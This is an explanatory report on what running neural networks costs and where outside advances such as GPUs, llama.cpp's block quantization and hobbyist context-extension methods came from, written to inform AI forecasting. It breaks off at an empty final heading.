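# Unexpected breakthroughs from outside deep learning research in how neural networks are run

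## What does running a neural network involve, and what counts as an outside breakthrough?

A neural network is a large set of stored numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. The cost of running that procedure determines how much people can use an AI system once it is built. Forecasts of AI usually extend existing trends in chips, spending and algorithms, so they could miss a far cheaper or faster way of running networks if it came from work that researchers in deep learning (the study of networks with many layers) were not following. Judging how likely that is requires knowing which parts of the computation take the most time, because most proposed speed-ups affect only one part.

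### Weights, layers and tokens

The stored numbers are the network's weights. They are arranged in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. The main step inside a layer is matrix multiplication. To get one outgoing number, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. It then repeats this with a different set of weights for each of the other outgoing numbers. For example, Meta's language model Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, passes lists of 4,096 numbers between them, and widens each list to 14,336 numbers in the part of the layer called the feed-forward block. One matrix that converts a list between those two sizes holds about 59 million weights, so using it once takes about 59 million multiplications and about as many additions.

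Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The software turns each token into a list of numbers and sends it through the layers. Every layer has an attention block as well as the feed-forward block. In the attention block, the calculation for one token uses the tokens before it. The last step produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole network again to get the next.

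Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly making small adjustments on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished network to produce an answer. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) count two operations per weight for each token at inference, one multiplication and one addition. The lecture slides *COS597A lec1* give six for training, because adjusting the weights requires further passes. More importantly, training text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. It can process the user's prompt the same way, in a phase called prefill. It must generate the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each token depends on the one before.

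### The speed limit for one user

A chip keeps the weights in memory beside the processor and must move them to its arithmetic units before it can multiply with them. The fast storage on the processor itself holds only tens of megabytes, so the chip must read the weights of any larger model again for every new token. The rate at which it can read from memory is its memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA's H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that was first used for video games and now runs most large networks. NVIDIA lists its memory as 141 GB and its memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second. A model with eight billion 16-bit (two-byte) weights takes up 16 GB. Reading the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, which limits output for a single user to 300 tokens a second. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 GB and the limit rises to 1,200 tokens a second.

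The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. NVIDIA's headline rates assume a shortcut that works only when half the weights are zero. For 8-bit numbers, *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives half the headline rate. Halving the 16-bit rate in the same way leaves about 990 trillion operations a second. One token needs 16 billion operations, which take 16 microseconds, while the reading takes 3,300, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. This imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

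*How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, treats the time to read the weights as a fair estimate of how long real systems take, often within a factor of 1.5. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) found that real systems can fall further short of the cap. Chen timed Llama 3.1 8B and two similar models on four NVIDIA chips, with one user at a time. With a text of about 2,000 tokens, Llama reached 78% of the bandwidth limit on the L4, a slow chip, but only 30% on the H100, the H200's predecessor. Part of the loss on the H100 came from delays in launching the calculation's many small steps one after another. When Chen recorded the sequence once and replayed it whole, one of the other models ran 26% faster on the H100 and 3% faster on the L4.

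Actual speeds can fall even further below the 4-bit cap. On the L4, three 4-bit versions of the same 7-billion-weight model ran between 1.05 and 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit original, depending on the code that handled the compressed weights. The H200 also has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, as SemiAnalysis notes, so storing weights in 4 bits reduces the data it has to read but not the calculation it has to do. The 1,200 figure is best taken as an upper limit that good software might approach.

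An operator can get past 300 tokens a second by dividing the weights among several chips, which then read their shares at the same time. Erdil (2025) models the limits of this approach in Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Reading time falls in proportion to the number of chips, but the chips must also exchange partial results several times per layer, and the time for that grows roughly with the square root of their number. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more slows the answer down because the extra communication takes longer than the reading time saved. Erdil derives a rule of thumb from this model that the attainable speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A new memory technology with ten times the bandwidth would therefore make the fastest possible answer only a little over two times faster.

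### Many users on one chip

With so much arithmetic capacity idle, operators handle requests in batches. The chip reads a weight once and applies it to the current token of every user in the batch. For a single chip and short texts, Erdil gives the time per token as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $b$ the number of users and $C$ the operations per second. The left-hand term is the reading time, and $b$ does not appear in it. Until the arithmetic catches up, another user costs nothing: everybody still gets up to 300 tokens a second, and the chip's total output climbs with each arrival. The two terms meet at $b^* = pC/2B$, about 206 users for the H200 at 16 bits, with a total near 62,000 tokens a second. Past that point each answer slows down and the total stays flat.

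The formula leaves out attention, which makes it far too optimistic for long texts. To write the next token, the network uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The chip must also read this cache at every step, and users cannot share it because each has a different text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the cache for Llama 3 8B at 537 MB for about 4,000 tokens and at 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights, for 128,000.

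How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the corrected minimum time per step when memory is the bottleneck by adding the size of the weights to the size of one cache per user, then dividing the total by the bandwidth. For an H200 and texts of about 4,000 tokens, the formula gives these ceilings.

| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second for the chip |
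|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 ms | 290 | 290 |
| 8 | 4.2 ms | 237 | 1,890 |
| 32 | 6.9 ms | 145 | 4,630 |
| 128 | 17.7 ms | 57 | 7,250 |

Serving 128 users at once instead of one multiplies the chip's total output by 25 but cuts the speed of each answer to a fifth. With texts of 128,000 tokens, a lone user could get at most 145 tokens a second, and only seven such texts would fit in the chip's memory.

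*Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (2026) tested the serving program vLLM and found that total output rose in line with batch size while the time per answer stayed near 20 seconds, as expected when the caches are small beside the weights. Larger batches eventually stop raising throughput. *SLIM* (2026) studied the 7-billion-weight model Mistral-7B and found that throughput had levelled off by 256 requests, with memory bandwidth nearly saturated and the arithmetic units still well below their peak. Pope and colleagues describe a network of over 500 billion weights whose caches, for 512 users with 2,048 tokens each, take up 3 TB, three times the size of the weights.

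"Faster" can therefore mean higher speed for each user or more total output from each chip. The first matters to the person waiting for a reply, and the second largely determines the price of a token. A method can greatly improve one without changing the other.

### Where a gain can arise

One way to run a network more efficiently is to do fewer operations. Mixtral 8×7B routes each token through a few of its sub-networks, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token, by Patel and Singh's count. All 46.7 billion must still be in memory.

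Another way to run a model faster is to move fewer bytes, since the number of bytes moved almost entirely determines the speed for a single user. Quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits, shrinks the weights, and changes to the attention block can shrink the cache. At 4,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B needs a 2.1 GB cache, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs a quarter of that because its attention units share keys and values in groups. For an older 13-billion-weight model on eight Google chips, How To Scale Your Model calculates that a cache one-fifth the size would raise the theoretical output for a batch of 240 users from 964 tokens a second to 4,529.

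Even a circuit that multiplied instantly and used no energy would hardly speed up a single user's answer, since multiplication takes half a percent of the time. It would not save much energy there either. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Faster, more efficient multipliers help in training and prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. They also help decode if the weights can be kept where the multiplication happens.

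The remaining option is to make better use of the existing chip. Chen's results suggest how much this can help. With the best 4-bit code, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token. An H100 running the 16-bit model with the replay trick took 11.8 milliseconds, despite having eleven times the bandwidth.

In principle, there is room for a very large gain. If reading weights took no time, the H200's arithmetic units could supply one user with 62,000 tokens a second, about 200 times the present cap. They can now reach that rate only across many users combined. Taalas, a Toronto start-up that etches the weights of one model permanently into a chip, claims about 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B and says this is 74 times the speed of an H200. That implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200, which is plausible given the 300-token cap. AI Central's *Hardwired* found no independent test of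 the 17,000 figure.

### What makes an advance an outside one

An outside advance is an improvement in running neural networks that comes from people, fields or published work that mainstream deep learning researchers were paying little attention to. An advance may be outside in one of these three senses but not in another.

A breakthrough can count as outside because of who made it. In this sense, it qualifies if it came from someone without a post in deep learning research, such as a hobbyist, a student, or a programmer in another trade, regardless of where the idea originated.

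A breakthrough is from outside in the sense of field if the idea comes from another field, such as graphics, physics or databases, though the person who carries it over may be a professor of computer science. SLIDE, a method from Rice University, fits this description. insideHPC (2020) describes how Anshumali Shrivastava and two graduate students recast the training of a network as a search problem and solved it with hash tables, a standard device for looking up records. Shrivastava said that it could beat GPUs while running on an ordinary processor. His claim covers only training, and only one type of network on large recommendation datasets, so SLIDE is better evidence of borrowing between fields than of a general speed-up. Clark (2016), in *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, expected a lot of such borrowing because researchers in many academic fields were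 taking up neural networks. If he was right, more ideas became available from other fields, but more insiders could also spot them.

Work can also be outside the field's attention, meaning that anyone could have read it but hardly anyone pursued it. Neural networks were once in this position. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that gave the impression that neural networks were a backwater, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. An idea can be neglected for reasons other than its quality. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, discusses the "hardware lottery", in which an approach wins partly because it happens to suit the machines people already own. Weak ties between universities and companies may add to the neglect. Ma and Patterson observe that industry wrote about 40% of the papers at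 computer architecture conferences in 1976 and under 4% at a leading one in 2025.

Advances that large AI laboratories and their chip suppliers routinely make do not count as outside breakthroughs, even when they are impressive. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, redesigned attention to shrink the KV cache roughly tenfold compared with the standard design, according to Patel and Singh. A steady flow of such improvements produced the trend, so a forecast that extends the trend already includes more of them, and treating them as surprises would count them twice. An outside advance matters to a forecast only to the extent that it adds improvement beyond the trend.

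People can reasonably disagree about what counts as an outside breakthrough. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, describes company teams in which chip architects and machine-learning researchers design algorithms and hardware together. If such a team uses an idea from circuit design, the idea comes from another field, but the person who contributed it already works alongside deep learning researchers. Taalas is also hard to classify. AI Central reports that it has 25 people, drawn from AMD, Apple, Google, Nvidia and Tenstorrent, and that its chief executive had founded Tenstorrent, a chip company. They look like outsiders to deep learning research, but they are plainly not outsiders to the AI chip industry.

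How much attention an idea had received is the hardest of the three to judge, because it is a matter of degree and people tend to assess it afterwards, when they know which neglected paper turned out to matter. A loose reading of the definition would include almost every advance, since most ideas can be traced to some other subject, but requiring an amateur with a foreign idea that nobody had noticed would exclude almost all of them. A case that meets only one of the senses can still be informative, as long as it is clear which one.

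## How did chips made for video games come to run neural networks?

The GPU is the best-known case of an outside advance. Chip makers developed it to draw video games, and between 2004 and 2012 a few research groups worked out how to run neural networks on it. The hardware came from another field, but most of these researchers already worked on neural networks or on recognizing text and images.

### Why a drawing chip can multiply matrices

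A game has to compute the color of every pixel on the screen many times a second. The calculation is much the same for each pixel, and none depends on another pixel's result, so a GPU can process as many pixels at once as its circuits allow. By the early 2000s, programmers could write this calculation themselves as a short program called a pixel shader. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) explains that the chip runs the shader once per pixel and that the shader can set only that pixel's values. The chip can therefore process the pixels in any order.

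Matrix multiplication has the same structure, since each entry of the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, computed these sums on a graphics card by having it draw a picture. They stored the weights as a texture, an image that games wrap around an object, and the inputs as a second texture. They had the card draw a rectangle that filled the screen. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the shader combined row $i$ of the weights with column $j$ of the inputs, so the pixel's "color" was one entry of the matrix product. Another drawing pass finished the layer, and the resulting picture became the input texture for the next one. Oh and Jung took the multiplication method from a 2003 book on shader programming.

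GPUs suited neural networks by accident. Graphics engineers wanted better-looking games, and neural networks had relied on matrix multiplication for decades before GPUs could do it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls the GPU's arrival a "hardware fluke". Other learning methods suited the chips less well. Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbor search and several more because they needed too much access to memory.

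### The first attempts

Oh and Jung, of the School of Media at Soongsil University in Seoul, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card to run a neural network that looked for text in pictures. Their paper is therefore directly about inference, unlike most of the later ones. The network examined an 11-by-11-pixel window around each point, and they gathered many windows into one matrix to give the chip enough parallel work, much as operators now batch requests from many users. The card ran the network about 20 times as fast as a CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, but this figure is hard to interpret because they did not name the CPU. Almost nine-tenths of the card's time went on turning the data into textures.

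Steinkraus and Simard, at Microsoft Research, and Buck, who had moved from Stanford to NVIDIA, made a more careful comparison, and its results were less favorable to the GPU. They tested a two-layer network that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The baseline was ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, and they also tried Intel's tuned mathematics library on the same processor. The table gives speeds as multiples of the baseline. Hidden units are the numbers that the first layer passes to the second.

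| Job | Tuned library on the CPU | ATI card | NVIDIA card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 200 hidden units | 2.1 | 2.1, but inaccurate | 1.3 |
| Running, 200 hidden units | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Training, 1,000 hidden units | 2.2 | 7.0, but inaccurate | 3.3 |
| Running, 1,000 hidden units | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

A graphics card was not worth buying for the small network. For the large one, the NVIDIA card trained 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code but only 1.5 times as fast as the tuned library. The ATI card calculated with 24-bit numbers, which were not precise enough for the tiny adjustments made during training, and its error rate was about twice the CPU's. That precision was enough to run a trained network, which the card did about three times as fast as the tuned library.

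Simard and two other Microsoft researchers then turned to convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights across an image. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006), they rewrote this sliding computation as one large matrix multiplication. On character-recognition tasks, their GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original code. With the matrix multiplication and a tuned CPU library, the code ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast without a graphics card, so most of the gain came from better software.

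These programs were also awkward to write. Gauntt (2010) describes another early attempt, by Rolfes in 2004, that mixed graphics commands with hand-tuned low-level code and depended on specific hardware.

### CUDA and the doubts about it

On 8 November 2006, NVIDIA announced CUDA, which let programmers run calculations on GPUs without having to express them as graphics tasks. NVIDIA (2006) described it as a new architecture for computing on GPUs, together with the first compiler that let people program them in C, a common general-purpose language. The company claimed speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches.

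CUDA also let parts of a calculation share their results. Under the old system, one pixel could not use another's value, so Steinkraus and colleagues had to split each row-by-column sum into pieces and add them in further passes. CUDA groups threads, the parallel strands of a program, into blocks (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). The threads in a block can exchange numbers through a small, very fast memory and can wait for one another.

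Video game players paid for much of this. The first cards that could run CUDA cost $599 and $449, and Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) said their initial target market was "hardcore gamers". NVIDIA suggested using the new computing features for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modeling, but did not list neural networks. According to Understanding AI, chief executive Jensen Huang was not specifically thinking about them.

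Many investors thought CUDA was a mistake. Understanding AI quotes a *New Yorker* article in which the podcaster Ben Gilbert recalls NVIDIA spending billions on an obscure corner of scientific computing. The company's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, but that is weak evidence about CUDA, since the financial crisis hit most shares that year. The fall in CUDA downloads for three years after their 2009 peak is stronger evidence. Also in 2009, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher at the University of Toronto, told NVIDIA that he had just advised a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards. He asked for a free one, and the company refused.

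### From faster networks to larger ones

Raina and colleagues at Stanford used the extra speed to train bigger networks. They worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. Earlier published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the Stanford team wanted 100 million. Training ran 12.9 to 72.6 times as fast on an NVIDIA GTX 280 as on a dual-core CPU with a tuned library. For the largest network in that test, which had 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took almost 35 hours.

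That baseline was fair, but the largest speedup was partly due to the CPU's poor performance on large networks. Between the second and third sizes tested, the number of weights grew about ninefold. The card's running time grew in proportion, while the CPU's grew 31-fold. On a different design, in which each unit was connected to only a patch of the image, the card was about ten times as fast as the CPU.

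The paper reports only running times, so it doesn't show whether a larger network was worth having. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) gave some evidence that it was. They used the standard training method from the 1980s to train plain networks with up to 12 million weights, slightly distorting the MNIST digit images at every pass to create new examples. The best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with the previous record of 0.39%, which was set by a more complicated method.

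The researchers' GTX 280 graphics card did the network calculations 40 times as fast as a Core 2 Quad CPU. Training the best network took 114.5 hours on the card, so it would have taken about six months on the CPU. The researchers acknowledged that the CPU's parallel instructions could in theory make it up to four times faster. If their baseline did not use those instructions, the card's advantage over tuned CPU code might have been closer to tenfold.

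In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by the same group, reported the best published results on three benchmarks of small images, using convolutional networks on GPUs. AlexNet, the network that persuaded most of the field, took on a much harder task a year later. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it on 1.2 million photographs to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, as described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from the top five guesses of a variant of AlexNet for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

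AlexNet had 60 million weights. According to Understanding AI, its design differed little from that of a 1998 network with 60,000. AlexNet was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one GTX 580 card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each of two cards and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. They reported this training time, not a speed-up over a CPU. Understanding AI's figure of "hundreds of times faster" is best treated as a loose estimate, since it is well above what Raina's and Cireşan's groups measured. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve their results.

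### Cheap hardware and the decision to use it

The graphics industry supplied a cheap parallel processor, but the belief that networks should be far larger came from deep learning researchers, some of whom did not depend on GPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days, using 1,000 ordinary machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. One co-author, Andrew Ng, had also co-written the Stanford paper on GPUs three years earlier.

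Hooker notes that another group did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Without graphics chips, large networks would therefore probably still have arrived, but later and mainly at companies that could afford a data center. With GPUs, a university group could run such experiments. The two cards used for AlexNet cost $500 each at release, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki.

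The use of GPUs for neural networks came only partly from outsiders. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks, and Raina, Madhavan and Ng were at a leading computer science department. Oh and Jung, whose paper was about detecting text, come closest to being outsiders. NVIDIA's engineers were outside deep learning, but they were not trying to improve it.

### What could a forecaster have known in 2005?

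Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, so the advantage they had measured would grow with each generation. The latest GPU upgrade had doubled their speed. They also noted that manufacturers had good reason to make the chips more general-purpose, which NVIDIA did the following year.

The reported speed advantage of GPUs over CPUs in training rose from 3.3 times in 2005 to about 40 times in Cireşan's work in 2010, doubling roughly every 17 months. This rate is only a rough estimate because the networks and baselines differ, but it is in line with the growth that the 2005 paper implied. Calculations became cheaper over this period, although the price of a good card did not fall much. Steinkraus and colleagues put high-end cards at $200 to $500, about what AlexNet's cards cost several years later.

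There were also good reasons for doubt in 2005. Compared with the tuned library, the GPU sped up training by a factor of only 1.5, and it didn't speed up small networks at all. Earlier attempts to build special hardware for machine learning had usually ended "in disaster", in Steinkraus and colleagues' words, because the machines were expensive, poorly supported and soon obsolete. They argued, correctly, that GPUs would avoid this fate because gamers would keep paying for new ones whatever happened to neural networks.

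It was much harder to know that neural networks would be worth the computation. Cireşan and colleagues recall that plain deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, which is why so few people had tried training large ones. Most vision researchers thought that a good system had to be carefully designed by hand. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun because it used neural networks. They also say that deep networks had needed far more labeled data and computation. The ImageNet collection did not appear until 2009, and other methods won its first two competitions.

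Still, there was some reason to expect this in advance. Raina and colleagues argued in 2009 that larger networks might perform much better, and they could point to work on language, some of it from 2001, in which simple models trained on far more data had beaten complex ones. That evidence was enough to justify trying larger networks, but not to predict confidently that they would succeed.

On balance, the shift was only partly foreseeable. In 2005 a forecaster could reasonably have expected GPUs to run neural networks at least ten times as fast as CPUs within several years, but would have had little reason to think this mattered much outside handwriting recognition and similar tasks. Today, AI companies already pay for all the computation they can get, so they could use a comparable speedup from cheap hardware without anyone first having to show that large networks are useful.

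## What have programmers outside the laboratories changed?

In 2023, a few programmers changed how people run language models within weeks, using only software and Meta's trained weights. Graphics chips had taken most of a decade to reach neural networks, after an entire industry had built them. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, got a model with 7 billion weights running on a laptop. A few months later, people posting under pseudonyms found a way to make models handle texts several times longer than those they were trained on, and it needed little computation.

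### A language model on a MacBook

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”* that Meta's code required NVIDIA hardware. The smallest model took up 13 GB at 16 bits per weight. Two weeks later, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program in plain C and C++ that ran this model on a MacBook's ordinary processor. He wrote in its first description, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, that he had "hacked" it "in an evening" and did not know whether it worked correctly.

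In the run that Gerganov printed, the compressed model took up 4,017 MB and produced a token every 61 milliseconds, or 16 a second. According to another early version of the llama.cpp description, the text usually became incoherent after 30 to 40 tokens. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-weight model on his own laptop one night and the 13-billion-weight one the next morning. Within three days, other people had the smaller model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about 10 seconds a token, and on a phone at 26 seconds a token.

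A laptop could do this because the task needs little memory bandwidth. Reading 4 GB every 61 milliseconds takes less than 70 GB a second, under 2% of the H200's bandwidth, and that is enough to generate 16 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

### How block quantization works

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If all the weights in a matrix shared one step size, a single unusually large weight would force the step to be large, and most of the others would round to zero. llama.cpp avoids this by cutting each matrix into blocks of 32 weights and giving every block its own step size, called the scale. For its basic 4-bit format, Q4_0, it handles a block as follows:

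1. It takes the weight furthest from zero and divides it by −8 to get the scale, $d$.
2. It divides every weight in the block by $d$ and rounds the result to a whole number $q$ between −8 and 7.
3. It stores the 32 whole numbers in 4 bits each, and $d$ once.

To use a weight, the program multiplies $q$ by $d$. If the weight furthest from zero is −0.16, $d$ is 0.02. Dividing a weight of 0.047 by $d$ gives 2.35, which rounds to 2, so the program uses 0.04 instead. Rounding changes a weight by at most 0.01, except close to +0.16, where $q$ would have to exceed its maximum of 7. If the entire matrix shared one scale and contained a single weight of −1.6, $d$ would be 0.2 and every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 would become zero.

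The scale takes 16 bits, so the cost per weight is

$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 16}{32} = 4.5\ \text{bits}$$

llama.cpp at first used a 32-bit scale, which brought storage to 5 bits per weight. On 19 May 2023, *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* cut the scale to 16 bits and shrank the 7-billion-weight file from 4.0 to 3.5 GB with no measurable loss of accuracy. The time per token barely changed, though it should have fallen by about a tenth if reading the weights had been the only bottleneck.

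Smaller blocks are more accurate but need more scales. Later formats reduce the space this takes by compressing the scales too. In one format by a programmer known as ikawrakow, 256 weights share a 16-bit scale, and each group of 16 has a 6-bit scale and one bit that selects between two sets of values. The total is again exactly 4.5 bits per weight.

### What was lost, and what was already known

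Programmers usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts real text, so a lower perplexity is better. These are llama.cpp's own figures from May 2023, for models run on eight processor threads.

| Model | Bits per weight | File size | Perplexity | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 16 | 13.0 GB | 5.91 | 122 ms |
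| LLaMA 7B | 4.5 | 3.5 GB | 6.16 | 43 ms |
| LLaMA 13B | 16 | 25.0 GB | 5.25 | 240 ms |
| LLaMA 13B | 4.5 | 6.8 GB | 5.39 | 73 ms |

Compression raised perplexity by 4.2% for the 7B model and 2.5% for the 13B model. The compressed 13B model was half the size of the uncompressed 7B model, ran faster and predicted text better. Someone with a fixed amount of memory could therefore get better predictions by compressing a larger model than by running a smaller one uncompressed.

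Perplexity can hide damage to particular skills. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) tested llama.cpp's formats on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The most aggressive 3-bit format lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 69.5 to 65.5, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6 to 68.3. A slightly larger 3-bit format recovered more than half of that loss. ikawrakow reports that the newer format at 4.5 bits raised this model's perplexity by 1.77%, compared with 2.9% for an earlier format of the same size.

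Researchers had already published quantization methods in 2022, including LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and GPTQ, which can use 4 or fewer. GPTQ is more sophisticated than Gerganov's rounding because it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error. Gerganov contributed a self-contained program that ran models with low-bit weights on computers people already owned. Contributors then designed and tuned new formats through pull requests (proposed code changes). This was quick, but Kurt found that it left users choosing among a dozen formats based on anecdotes and perplexity figures, with no common set of tests.

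Gerganov himself was an outsider, but he took the idea from mainstream research. Other programmers soon made changes closer to the model's design.

### Longer texts by squeezing positions together

A language model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens, roughly four pages of English. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023) tried the obvious remedy of further training (fine-tuning) on longer texts, but more than 10,000 training steps extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens.

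The obstacle is the way the model keeps track of word order. When attention compares the current token with an earlier one, it matches two lists of numbers, the query and the key. In LLaMA each list has $d = 128$ numbers. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, groups them into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point about the origin. For a token at position $m$, pair $j$ (counting from 0 to 63) turns through the angle

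$$m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad b = 10{,}000$$

When the model compares tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, only the difference between the two rotations, $(m-n)\,\theta_j$, affects the result, so attention responds to how far apart the tokens are. The fastest pair completes a circle every 6.3 tokens, which helps the model tell neighboring tokens apart. The slowest pair would need about 54,000 tokens, so it turns only 14 degrees within LLaMA's window.

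Beyond position 2,048, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model breaks down. Chen and colleagues measured perplexities above 1,000, about the same as an untrained model's.

A programmer known as kaiokendev described a simple fix in a blog post in June 2023. If the new window is $s$ times the old one, divide every position by $s$:

$$m \rightarrow \frac{m}{s}$$

To reach 8,192 tokens, $s$ is 4, so position 6,000 becomes position 1,500. Every angle then stays within the range seen in training, but neighboring tokens are now only a quarter of a position apart, so the model needs a little fine-tuning.

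Chen and colleagues had found the same method, which they called position interpolation, and learned of kaiokendev's post just before they released their paper. With 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, they extended LLaMA 7B to 32,768 tokens. On long books, perplexity fell from 7.20 for the original model with 2,048 tokens to 6.77 for the extended model with its full window, so the model was making some use of the extra text. They also showed that the method worked for models of up to 65 billion weights and proved a bound on the error in the attention scores. Their fine-tuning used between 32 and 128 data-center GPUs. Hobbyists reported good results with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

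Meta was about to publish its work on interpolation, so the method would have become public at almost the same time without kaiokendev. For a forecaster, that timing matters more than who was first, because it means that an outsider's real discovery can add almost nothing to the trend.

### Raising the frequency base

Interpolation slows all 64 pairs equally, including the fast ones that the model uses to tell neighbors apart. In a post on the discussion site Reddit, a user called bloc97 proposed leaving the positions alone and raising the base $b$ instead:

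$$b' = b \cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}$$

bloc97 called this "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. Earlier work with that theory had shown that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their input lacks fast-changing components. The exponent makes the slowest pair slow down by exactly $s$ while the fastest does not change. For LLaMA and a fourfold stretch, the new base is about 40,900. The table shows how many tokens a pair needs for one full turn.

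| Pair | Original | Interpolation | Raised base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest ($j=0$) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Middle ($j=32$) | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 |
| Slowest ($j=63$) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning. After a fourfold stretch, perplexity with 2,048 tokens of context rose from 4.05 to 7.09 with interpolation but only to 4.27 with the raised base. At the full 8,192 tokens, interpolation did better, scoring 6.18 while the raised base went above 10. This happened because the raised base had slowed some fairly slow pairs by less than a factor of four, so they still turned past the angles covered in training. Users could avoid this by setting $s$ higher than they needed. With $s$ at 8, the raised base scored 4.24 at the same length. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, notes that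 the raised base did worse than interpolation after fine-tuning.

YaRN is a compromise between the two. It keeps the speed of pairs that complete more than 32 turns within the original window, slows pairs that complete less than one turn by the full factor $s$, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also sharpens attention slightly, multiplying the scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, or about 1.6 for a sixteenfold stretch.

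Peng and colleagues credit kaiokendev and bloc97 by name, along with a Reddit post by a user called emozilla. The paper's contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", so Peng and Quesnelle were almost certainly two of the posters they credited. By then both belonged to Nous Research, a group that works on open models. In 2024, less than a year after their posts, they presented *YaRN* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

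### How large was the saving?

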